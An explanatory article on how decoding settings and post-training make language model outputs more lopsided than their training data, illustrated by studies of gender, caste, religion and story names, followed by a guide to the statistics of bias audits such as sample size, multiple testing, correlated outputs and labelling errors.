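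The training corpora of most leading commercial models are hidden, so researchers can only compare the models' outputs with an open corpus and assume the hidden one is similar. This assumption is reasonable for facts, which tend to be rare or common across all English web corpora. It is riskier for the share of women or Nigerians in a model's stories, because the post-training data is usually hidden too. In the OLMo models, post-training changed the share of women more than pretraining did.

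## Why outputs can be more lopsided than the training data

The proportions in a base model's outputs can stay close to those in its training corpus. GPT-NeoX, for example, named countries at nearly the rates found in the Pile. Assistants' outputs are often much more lopsided. The extra skew can come from post-training and from the rule that picks each token, and the two effects can compound.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

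A model gives every possible next token a score, z. The software turns the scores into probabilities with

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where the sum covers all tokens and T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from the model's own probabilities. Lowering it is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. If a model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40%, a temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers, and the share of "he" becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

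| Temperature | 60/40 choice | 95/5 choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 95/5 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 99.7/0.3 |
| 0.2 | 88/12 | Minority appears about once in 2.5 million draws |
| Always the likeliest option | 100/0 | 100/0 |

Small groups lose the most. At 0.5, the 40% option keeps about three-quarters of its share, while the 5% option keeps about a twentieth.

A group can even lose a majority this way if its probability is spread over many names. Suppose a model is choosing a character's name. Two names from group A have a probability of 20% each, and twenty names from group B have 3% each, so group B has 60% in total. At a temperature of 0.5, group A gets 82% of the characters. If the software always takes the most likely name, group A gets all of them.

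Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95%, and discards the rest. If the model gives one religion a 96% probability and another 4% at the word that determines which religion appears, a 95% cut-off eliminates the second religion, even at a temperature of 1.

Decoding can't be the whole explanation, since the outputs of OLMo 7B's base version tracked its corpus under all four decoding settings that Thaler and colleagues tried. Post-training changes the probabilities themselves, so the skew it adds is present even at a temperature of 1.

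### How a taste for familiar text narrows a model

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this "typicality bias" affects the ratings developers use in post-training. They model the reward for an answer as

reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability of the answer)

where α is the strength of the bias. Training from human preferences usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution to that problem is

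new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. The rest of the formula has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and a 60/40 choice becomes 69/31 even at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities again, which gives 84/16.

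To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, where both answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. Some of this preference may be legitimate, because a typical answer can also be clearer. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so we can't simply put them into the formula to predict how much a given model's outputs will narrow.

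Training can also discard minority opinions when raters have no such bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) works through a choice between two answers in which the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

base model's probability × raters' preference

Suppose the base model gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer B. Multiplying each answer's probability by the share of raters who prefer it gives 0.99 × 0.4 for A and 0.01 × 0.6 for B, so the trained model still gives B only 1.5% of the time. The paper calls the extreme case preference collapse and reports it in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two older open models.

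*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where models often settle on a few of the solutions that earn equal reward. Such narrowing is called mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution.

### How much variety post-training removes

Zhang and colleagues had Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, write many poems from the same prompt, and measured how much the poems differed in meaning. The variety score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers (SFT) and 10.8% after preference training (DPO).

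Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. A third group of models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety in meaning:

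| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The example answers for Think came from only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much variety at that stage. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost more during DPO. Instruct training began from the Think model after SFT, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the choice of example answers affects when variety disappears.

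This may be why researchers disagree about which stage reduces variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), using 300 prompts and a different measure, also found that variety fell at every stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) instead cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the answers generated after post-training meant the same thing.

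On questions of fact, that can be an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured how much of the loss of variety remained when they counted only correct answers. Less than 10% remained on one programming test, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following detailed instructions. The models that skipped SFT and DPO kept their variety but were much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

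For creative writing, the 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, and those from the post-trained models were about as varied as 2.6. An automated judge preferred the post-trained stories more than 97% of the time. These stories had a more varied vocabulary than the base model's but more similar content, so a reader who sees a few of them may not notice the repetition. On questions about contested values, Think's answers were 78% less varied than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their scores can't show which viewpoints disappeared.

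By contrast, Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo 3's life stories more varied in meaning when the prompt specified a man. For women, the increase was smaller after SFT and statistically indistinguishable from zero after DPO. They gave the base model a different prompt, written in the first person, which may have narrowed its stories. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that post-training narrows every kind of output.

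### Models that cannot pick at random

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested the effect on shares by asking GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. In 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, it chose the first option every time. When they reversed the percentages, it settled on the second. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

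Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. For some of these requests, the top score was more than 14 above the next one. Restoring a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's software allows a maximum of 2.

Jang and colleagues then followed the problem through the training of OLMo 2. They measured the distance between the requested shares and the actual ones, where 0 is a perfect match:

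| Stage | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Further training by itself doesn't seem to be the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 with continued pretraining on trillions more tokens scored 0.168 (lower is better), slightly better than its base model at 0.203, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.540. The overall pattern has exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which matched a requested 70/30 split better after post-training than before.

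GPT-4o still had the information it needed. When Jang and colleagues asked it to write out the requested distribution instead of drawing from it, the average distance fell from 0.52 to 0.03.

Explicit requests to randomise are unusual, and a person asked once to pick A with a probability of 70% might also just pick A. But GPT-4o also often repeated a single answer when it played survey respondents, with no mention of randomness. Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same invented person 50 times, and for 57% of the combinations of question and person, all 50 answers were identical. Simulated surveys of this kind will therefore understate disagreement within a group as well as misjudge its average opinion.

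Newer models show the pattern in fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using bare requests such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% used at least one word from a set of 11. More than half contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character named Elias.

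These words are rare in novels, on the web and even in post-training data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, about 4%, contain any of them. The proportion rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models towards "safe" stories, because much of the other fiction involves copyrighted characters or adult content.

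The gap between 4% and 88.3% overstates the amplification somewhat. Many of the training stories answer specific requests, such as one for fan fiction about a particular cartoon, so they are a poor guide to what a model should produce when someone simply asks for a story. A fairer comparison would use only training stories that answer equally vague requests, where lighthouses may be much more common. Another limitation is that the other three models' training data is undisclosed. Still, the study is strong evidence that a word can dominate the output without dominating the training data.

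### When post-training changes the majority

Sharpening a distribution makes the most common option more common, but it can't change which option is most common. Training can turn a male majority into a female one only if it rewards stories about women for some reason other than familiarity. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, that reason would be part of the factor for true quality, which covers whatever raters or developers favour.

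Developers may skew outputs on purpose, through safety training meant to counter stereotypes. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without such training, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist, whereas newer assistants over-represented women. They infer that post-training caused the difference, but GPT-2 XL was also trained on a different corpus. Gadhia and colleagues' comparison of training stages within OLMo 3 is therefore better evidence. Neither study varied the safety examples separately, so the change could be an unintended effect of another part of post-training.

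Decoding then exaggerates the new majority. Suppose a base model makes 30% of engineers women, and post-training multiplies the odds of a woman by five. The share of women rises to 68%, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 82%. Gadhia and colleagues' results fit this. They tested four temperatures and estimated that the odds of a female character, averaged over 15 occupations, were about 2.5 times as high at 0.2 as at 1.0. Lowering the temperature would presumably make carpenters male even more often, though.

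### Caste and religion in stories about India

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the outputs were far more lopsided than the population. They had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in the Indian states of Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. Half the prompts asked only for a story about the ritual, and the researchers worked out the religion from details such as Vedic chants or a mosque. The other half also asked the model to mention the main participants' caste where relevant.

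Indian governments keep lists that sort castes into legal categories. Scheduled Castes include Dalits, whom other castes historically treated as untouchable. Scheduled Tribes are communities outside the caste system, and Other Backward Classes are disadvantaged castes in the middle of the hierarchy. The remaining castes, including the socially dominant ones, are called General. Seth and colleagues looked up each caste by hand and compared each category's share with official figures from 2011.

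They used three wordings and collected 100 stories for each combination of wording, state, ritual and type of prompt. In the baseline, the model wrote each story without seeing its earlier ones. In the other two, they included the model's earlier stories in the prompt and asked for "another" story or "a different" one.

General castes were heavily over-represented in the baseline stories. Across the four states, their share of birth stories exceeded their share of the population by between 34 percentage points (Odisha) and 54 (Uttar Pradesh). For death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. With 100 stories per combination, each share has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so chance can't account for gaps this large.

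Asking for variety had uneven effects. For General castes in birth stories, the results were:

| State | "Another" story | "A different" story |
|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | Below their population share | Close to it |
| Odisha | Below | Above |
| Tamil Nadu | Above, but less than in the baseline | Above |
| Uttar Pradesh | Above, but less than in the baseline | Above |

In Uttar Pradesh, an excess of up to 43 points remained. The overshoot in Rajasthan and Odisha suggests that the earlier stories in the prompt made the model less likely to repeat castes it had already used, but didn't steer it toward any particular balance. This also means that the stories weren't independent of one another, so the study's significance tests are less reliable for them than for the baseline.

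Religion was harder to shift. Hindus were over-represented in the baseline for every ritual and state, and asking for variety made little difference except in Odisha. More of the Odisha stories then featured religions other than Hinduism and Islam, but they often described these only as "tribal" without naming a tribe. Odisha also had the most invented castes. In its stories, 18.2% of the caste names matched no government list and nothing the researchers could find online, compared with 2.4% in Uttar Pradesh. Some of these stories would count as progress in a tally of groups, although they contain little real information about the people they supposedly represent.

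Marriages between caste categories were far more common in the stories than in reality. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may choose the bride's caste and the groom's separately. If the categories have shares p, the expected rate of mixed marriages is then

Σ p × (1 − p)

With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, for example, 62% of couples would be mixed. The observed rates broadly matched this. So a model can get every group's share right and still misrepresent how people live.

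The caste figures show which castes GPT-4 Turbo chose when a prompt raised the subject. They don't measure how often it would mention caste unprompted. All the prompts were in English. The benchmark is less certain for the General share because India's regular census counts Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes but not Other Backward Classes. An error in the benchmark could change the size of the gaps, but probably not by enough to eliminate gaps of 50 points.

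### Does the winner take all?

Seth and colleagues propose that language models have a "winner-take-all" tendency, in which even a slight advantage in the training data leads to near-total dominance in the output. They argue that plenty of text about Indian Muslims exists online, so the absence of Indian Muslims from the stories must come from the algorithm, and they cite models' tendency to produce statistically likely text. If they are right, diversifying the corpus would achieve little until minority groups became majorities within it.

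They could not see GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so they could not show that the advantage was slight. Muslims make up about 14% of India's population, but their share of English-language writing about weddings in Rajasthan could be much smaller. If 95% of that writing described Hindu weddings, a model whose stories were 97% Hindu would amplify the skew only a little.

The appeal to likelihood also runs together two different things. A decoder that always picks the likeliest token does produce winner-take-all results, but Seth and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which the software draws from the model's own probabilities. Pretraining, meanwhile, pushes those probabilities towards the shares in the corpus. If 60% of the relevant texts are Hindu and the model gives "Hindu" a probability of p, its average loss is

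−0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

Suppose 60% of the training examples for a prompt give one answer and 40% give another. If the model assigns probability p to the first answer and 1 − p to the second, its average cross-entropy loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This loss is lowest, at 0.67, when p is 0.6. At a p of 0.99 it is 1.85, so training would push the model back towards 60/40.

Real training is imperfect, but its errors can go in either direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fitted small GPT models to artificial languages whose true probabilities were known. Depending on the set-up, the models could be too concentrated or too spread out. Likelihood-based training therefore doesn't explain why outputs would consistently contain more of the majority than the training data does.

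Post-training is a better candidate. GPT-4 Turbo is a post-trained assistant, and Jang and colleagues saw its successor, GPT-4o, turn a requested 70/30 split into 100/0 at the same temperature. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked models to name a US state and compared the answers with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus. The models kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas. But when the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to the states' shares in RedPajama. RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's undisclosed corpus, but the comparison suggests that the model had learned roughly the right shares and that its ordinary answers exaggerated the differences between them.

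The caste results don't look like winner-take-all. If almost every character came from a General caste, there would be almost no marriages between caste categories, but the baseline wedding stories had more of these marriages than real life does. The religion results fit better, although a corpus that is already overwhelmingly Hindu would explain them equally well. Researchers could separate these explanations by taking a model with an open training corpus, giving the same prompts to its base and post-trained versions, and counting the castes and religions in the corpus.

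For now, it seems well established that some post-trained models strongly favour the leading option on some tasks, but this does not hold for language models in general. The corpus still matters because it helps determine which option leads.

### AI-written text in later corpora

When people publish a model's outputs, crawlers collect them and later models train on them. Developers also use one model's answers as training examples for another, as they did for Olmo 3 Think. If each model exaggerates the majority in its corpus, the next model's corpus will be more lopsided.

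In the best-known study on this subject, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive models on text from earlier ones and found that variety disappeared over the generations, starting with rare events. They called this model collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book summarising the work, explains that models produce rare things less often, so each generation loses more of them. Chance also contributes. If a group appears in one document in a thousand and the next model trains on 1,000 documents, there is a 37% probability that none of them mentions the group, in which case a model trained only on those documents cannot recover it.

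That experiment replaced human text with AI text, which *Position* (2026), a paper on the risk to communities with little online text, calls unrealistic. In real corpora, new AI text joins the human text already there. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises the theory that collapse is inevitable under full replacement, but that training can remain stable when AI text is added to human text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of the full-replacement result for a simple statistical model and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

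Stable doesn't mean balanced, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose human writing splits 60/40 between two groups, and every model sharpens the shares in its corpus as much as a temperature of 0.5 would. The table gives the majority's share of each new corpus:

| Corpus | AI text only | Half human, half AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% |
| 1st after | 69% | 65% |
| 2nd after | 84% | 68% |
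| 3rd after | 96% | 71% |
| Long run | 100% | 75% |

With half the text from humans, the minority survives, but its share falls from 40% to 25% of the corpus and to 10% of the models' outputs. It also survives with only 1% human text, but makes up about 0.4% of the corpus. The calculation ignores chance, filtering and attempts at correction, and real models won't all sharpen by the same amount. But it shows how average performance could remain good while a minority loses most of its representation. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for skills: keeping real data can limit a model's overall error, but repeated training on AI text can still erode rarer abilities.

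The same process could reverse a skew that post-training has introduced. If assistants write mostly about female engineers, their stories will raise the share of women mentioned near the word "engineer" in later corpora. The loop reinforces whatever models over-produce, such as stories about lighthouse keepers called Elias.

*Position* argues that small languages and dialects are especially exposed, because it takes less AI text to outnumber the human writing in them. Removing AI text before training may not protect them, since detectors can mistake unusual human language for AI text. A developer who relied on one could delete human writing in a rare dialect and keep fluent AI text in the standard language.

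## How many outputs it takes to see a bias

A single answer cannot reveal a skewed distribution, but a small sample can reveal many large skews. Of Hamilton and Mimno's 20,000 stories, 26.5% had a character named Elias. Someone who drew ten of those stories at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with an Elias and a 79% chance of finding at least two. Large-scale testing is needed to detect small gaps, biases affecting rare groups, and biases confined to particular combinations of attributes or particular contexts.

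### The arithmetic of sample size

Suppose a group's true share of a model's outputs is p and a tester collects n independent outputs. About 95% of the time, the share the tester observes will differ from p by no more than

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a share of 50% and 100 outputs, the margin of error is 1.96 × √0.0025, or about 10 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many outputs, so a margin of 1 point takes about 9,600.

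A missing group can be strong evidence much sooner. If a group should fill half the outputs, the chance that ten in a row omit it is ½ multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. A group that should fill 14% would be missing from ten outputs 22% of the time, which is weak evidence of anything. To have a 95% chance of seeing a group at least once, a tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

outputs, which is close to 3/p for small groups:

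| True share of outputs | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 14% | 20 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Measuring a group's share of a model's outputs takes far more outputs than seeing the group once. If the share is 0.1%, a tester needs about 96,000 outputs to estimate it to within a fifth of its value.

Comparing two groups takes more data than describing one, since both shares are uncertain. A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. The second figure is the test's power. For true shares p₁ and p₂, the number of outputs needed per group is roughly

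n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Shares to tell apart | Outputs per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,000 |

About half as many outputs are enough if one of the shares is a fixed figure, such as a census result. Even then, Seth and colleagues' 100 stories per combination would almost certainly have been too few to detect a caste gap of 2 points.

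### Combinations and contexts

Large tests also help when a bias affects people who belong to two groups at once. If one group accounts for 14% of outputs and another for 5%, and membership in the two is unrelated, only 0.7% of outputs will feature someone in both. A tester who wants 50 such people needs about 7,100 outputs. Finding out whether a gap between men and women is wider in one religion than in another means comparing two gaps. Detecting a difference between two gaps takes about four times as many outputs in total as detecting a single gap as large as that difference.

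*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that many audits also wrongly count a combination of attributes as a special case whenever the model treats it worse than either attribute alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than men, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression than Hindus. If the two biases simply add up, the model's ratings of a Muslim woman and a Hindu man differ by 3 points on anxiety and 4 on depression, a distance of √(3² + 4²), or 5. These audits would count that as a special case because 5 exceeds both 3 and 4.

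Rahul and colleagues instead predict each combination by adding up the separate effects of its attributes, then look for departures from that sum. They tested 738 pairs of identities on simulated answers with no such departures. The usual rule wrongly flagged 66.1 pairs per dataset on average, and their method flagged 0.09. When they added real departures, their method found 84% of them, while the usual rule found 32% even after they had repaired its significance test.

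They then had 13 open models rate 10,000 invented Indian personas on traits such as anxiety and agreeableness. Their method flagged 3.0% of the pairs, most often combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation. Not all of those flags are reliable, because rounding answers to a four- or five-point scale can itself create departures from the sum. On rounded simulated data, the method raised at least one false flag in 20% of datasets, although the target was 5%.

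Even 10,000 personas were too few for some questions. Rahul and colleagues left out 47 combinations of caste and class because each had fewer than 50 personas. A separate test that changed only the labels found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. An audit that finds no bias for a combination with few personas may not have tested that combination.

A bias can also be confined to certain contexts. Thaler and colleagues' design yields about a million responses from the base version of OLMo 7B, but only 50 for each combination of occupation, sentence opening and decoding setting, so the margin of error for each combination is up to 14 percentage points. The million responses mostly serve to cover many combinations, which can reveal differences between occupations that an overall average would hide.

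### False alarms from many tests

The more comparisons an audit makes, the more false alarms it produces. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) states that when there are no real effects, the expected number of false alarms is the number of tests multiplied by the significance level. An audit of four racial groups in 41 occupations and four models allows 656 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 33 would look significant even if the models were unbiased.

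In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) ran their own tests on random noise. Without correction for multiple comparisons, sets of 24 tests produced at least one false alarm between 83% and 95% of the time. The rate would be 71% for 24 independent tests at exactly the 5% level. Theirs was higher partly because each test was slightly too lenient.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 656 tests, a result needs a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect) below 0.05/656, or 0.000076. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but misses many real effects.

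The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported findings. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/656. They find the last p-value below its limit, then report that result and all those with smaller p-values. The limit for the 100th result is 0.0076, a hundred times Bonferroni's. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of invented workers, applies a false-discovery correction of this kind across its regression tests.

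A correction for multiple testing covers only the tests included in it. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrects for the many words it tests within each comparison, but not across its nine domains, its models or its metrics. It therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive, which seems right. For open-ended exploration, where nobody can count the tests, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise recommends reporting estimates with confidence intervals and making no claims of significance.

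### Correlated outputs

All the sample sizes above assume independent outputs. Running the same prompt 1,000 times in fresh conversations can give independent samples of the model's response to that prompt, but they all come from one prompt and one model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating them like answers from 1,000 different people makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication.

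When outputs come in clusters of m, and outputs in the same cluster have a correlation of c, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 stories and the correlation between stories from the same prompt is 0.3. The effective sample size is about 33 with 10 prompts and 100 stories each, but about 455 with 200 prompts and five stories each. Generating more stories from the same 10 prompts would hardly help, since the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/0.3, or about 33.

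Even a weak correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the clusters are large. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts in a conversation sway a model's next one. The study produced 8,387 scores from only 63 test items, about 133 per item, and the correlation within items was 0.066. Temkit calculates that the scores were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. That figure treats the 12 models as fixed, but a claim about language models in general has to treat each model as a cluster too. The correlation within models was lower, at 0.026, but each model supplied about 700 scores, so the same formula gives an effective sample of only about 440.

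The right calculation depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on all similar questions have wider confidence intervals, because a different set of questions might have given a different result. The same applies to bias, since a tester can measure very precisely how often one prompt produces female engineers and still know little about other prompts.

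One remedy is to average within each cluster and then test the averages. *PowerBench* (2026), which looks for bias in how models handle requests to shift power, calculates one bias score per model and tests the mean across up to 24 models. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) averages 1.9 billion data points by politician, country or company before testing. Another remedy is a mixed model, a regression that estimates the variation between prompts separately from the variation among repeated answers to the same prompt.

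Because outputs from the same prompt are correlated, the formula for telling 50% from 51% will underestimate how many outputs are needed if a tester plans to reuse a few prompts. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, suggests simulating the whole study. The tester generates data with a known bias and a realistic amount of variation between prompts, analyses it as planned, and counts how often the analysis finds the bias. The tester can estimate the variation from a small pilot.

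### Sensitivity to wording

Outputs from the same prompt resemble one another partly because they share its wording, so a tester who uses a single prompt may be measuring a quirk of that prompt. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) raises this concern about gender bias tests and cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy on a classification task by up to 76 points.

*BiAxisBias* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with various statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question. The verdict changed at least once in 17.1% of 1,600 model-statement pairs. But models can also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In a matched comparison of 320 pairs, three different wordings changed the verdict in 10.5% of pairs on average, and three runs of an identical prompt changed it in 6.25%. Much of the apparent effect of wording was therefore ordinary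 randomness. The 4.25-point difference is also uncertain, because the study covered only eight models and the confidence interval that allows for clustering by model runs from −0.53 to 8.97.

Some biases survive rewording. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) told models the identity of a person in a moral dilemma and measured whether the models' decisions moved towards or away from that person. The asymmetry found with the original wording persisted when the researchers repeated the test on 20 dilemmas with three alternative wordings and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In Rahul and colleagues' study, the same combinations stood out after rewording, but some effects changed direction, so a test with one wording could have identified the right combination but led to the wrong conclusion about who benefits.

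The remedy is to write many wordings of the prompt before seeing any results, include all of them in the analysis, and report how much the measured bias varies between them. Repeating one wording several times shows how much variation to expect from chance alone.

### Mistakes in labelling

Large audits usually use a word list or another language model to detect whether each output features a woman, a Muslim or a positive judgement. Generating more outputs doesn't correct the mistakes made at this step.

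Labelling mistakes distort the estimate most for rare groups. Suppose a group appears in 0.1% of stories, and the labeller catches every case but also wrongly labels 1% of the other stories. The measured share will be about 1.1%, and about ten of every eleven stories assigned to the group will be wrong. Sampling a million stories would make the estimate very precise, but it would still be about eleven times the true share.

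For common groups, random labelling errors usually shrink a gap. If 70% of characters are men and the labeller gets each gender right 90% of the time, it will label 66% of characters as men. A labeller that makes more mistakes about one group than another is worse, because it can create a gap where none exists.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a real example with essays on four topics. Six language models scored 860 essays, and their average scores agreed with human ratings at a level conventionally called "substantial". The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but those of trained human raters did not (p = 0.47). The models overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06, which was enough to produce a false finding with hundreds of essays. If the topics had been ethnic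 groups, the result would have looked like discrimination by whoever wrote the essays.

Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, people label a random subset of the outputs, and the tester calculates

corrected average = labeller's average on all outputs + average of (human label − labeller's label) on the subset

The method also includes the uncertainty in this correction, which simple subtraction would ignore. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each group or condition. If h is the number of human labels, N is the total number of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels, the effective sample size is

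h / (1 − ρ² × (1 − h/N))

With 50 human labels, 1,000 outputs and a ρ² of 0.6, this comes to 116. Increasing the outputs to a million raises it only to 125. Past a certain point, a tester gains far more from extra human labels or a better labeller than from extra outputs.

The labeller's settings can also change the result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the instructions to two model judges reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Temkit first read "yes" and "no" answers with a program that was better at recognising "no", which made the measured effect smaller. Even the improved version could not interpret 7% of answers. Depending on what those answers would have been, the standardised effect of −0.17 could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32.

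### When a bias probe has too little data

Researchers can also look for bias inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal states to predict which group a text is about. Its usual score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random text about one group above a random text about the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

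Hai and Li tested six models on gender, race, religion and age. The probes scored 1.0 every time on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". When only 30% of 300 texts mentioned a group, the same kind of probe scored between 0.67 and 0.73. A low score can therefore mean that few texts mention the group, and if few enough do, a probe will look no better than guessing.

Their theory estimates how many texts a probe needs. When the signal is weak, the number is approximately

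n = [2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s × a)]²

Here a is the share of texts that mention a group, and s is the distance between the two groups' internal states, relative to the spread within each group. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how many false alarms and missed effects the tester will accept. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, they add up to about 2.49. Halving either a or s quadruples the number of texts needed. If s is 1 and a is 10%, the tester needs about 2,600 texts.

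In the six models, the groups were so far apart (s between 8 and 40) that detection depended only on the share of relevant texts. With 300 texts, about 5% to 6% had to mention a group for the probe to detect anything, and even then an ideal probe would succeed only about half the time. The same theory implies that 80% power requires a share of about 9%. Hai and Li argue that a tester who finds nothing below that share should call the test "underpowered" rather than conclude that the model is unbiased.

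Probes are prone to pseudoreplication too. Hai and Li divided the same texts into training and test sets in five different ways, and an earlier version of their analysis counted the five results as independent. When they ran that version on noise, it gave false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%.

The theory assumes that texts without an explicit mention of a group carry no information about it. Hai and Li found that this is wrong for occupations. A probe trained only on explicit mentions of gender could partly tell male-dominated jobs from female-dominated ones in sentences that didn't explicitly mention gender. The models were also small and mostly old, and five of the six were versions of GPT-2 or BERT. The more basic limitation is that a successful probe shows only that a model represents gender, which it has to do to use pronouns correctly. Finding out whether it treats men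 and women differently requires looking at its outputs.

### Small effects and a billion users

With a million outputs for each of two groups, shares of 50.0% and 50.2% differ significantly (p = 0.005). This means only that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A tester should decide in advance what size of gap would matter, then report the gap with its confidence interval, which here runs from 0.06 to 0.34 percentage points. If the smallest gap that matters is 1 point, this result is good evidence that the model has no important bias on this measure.

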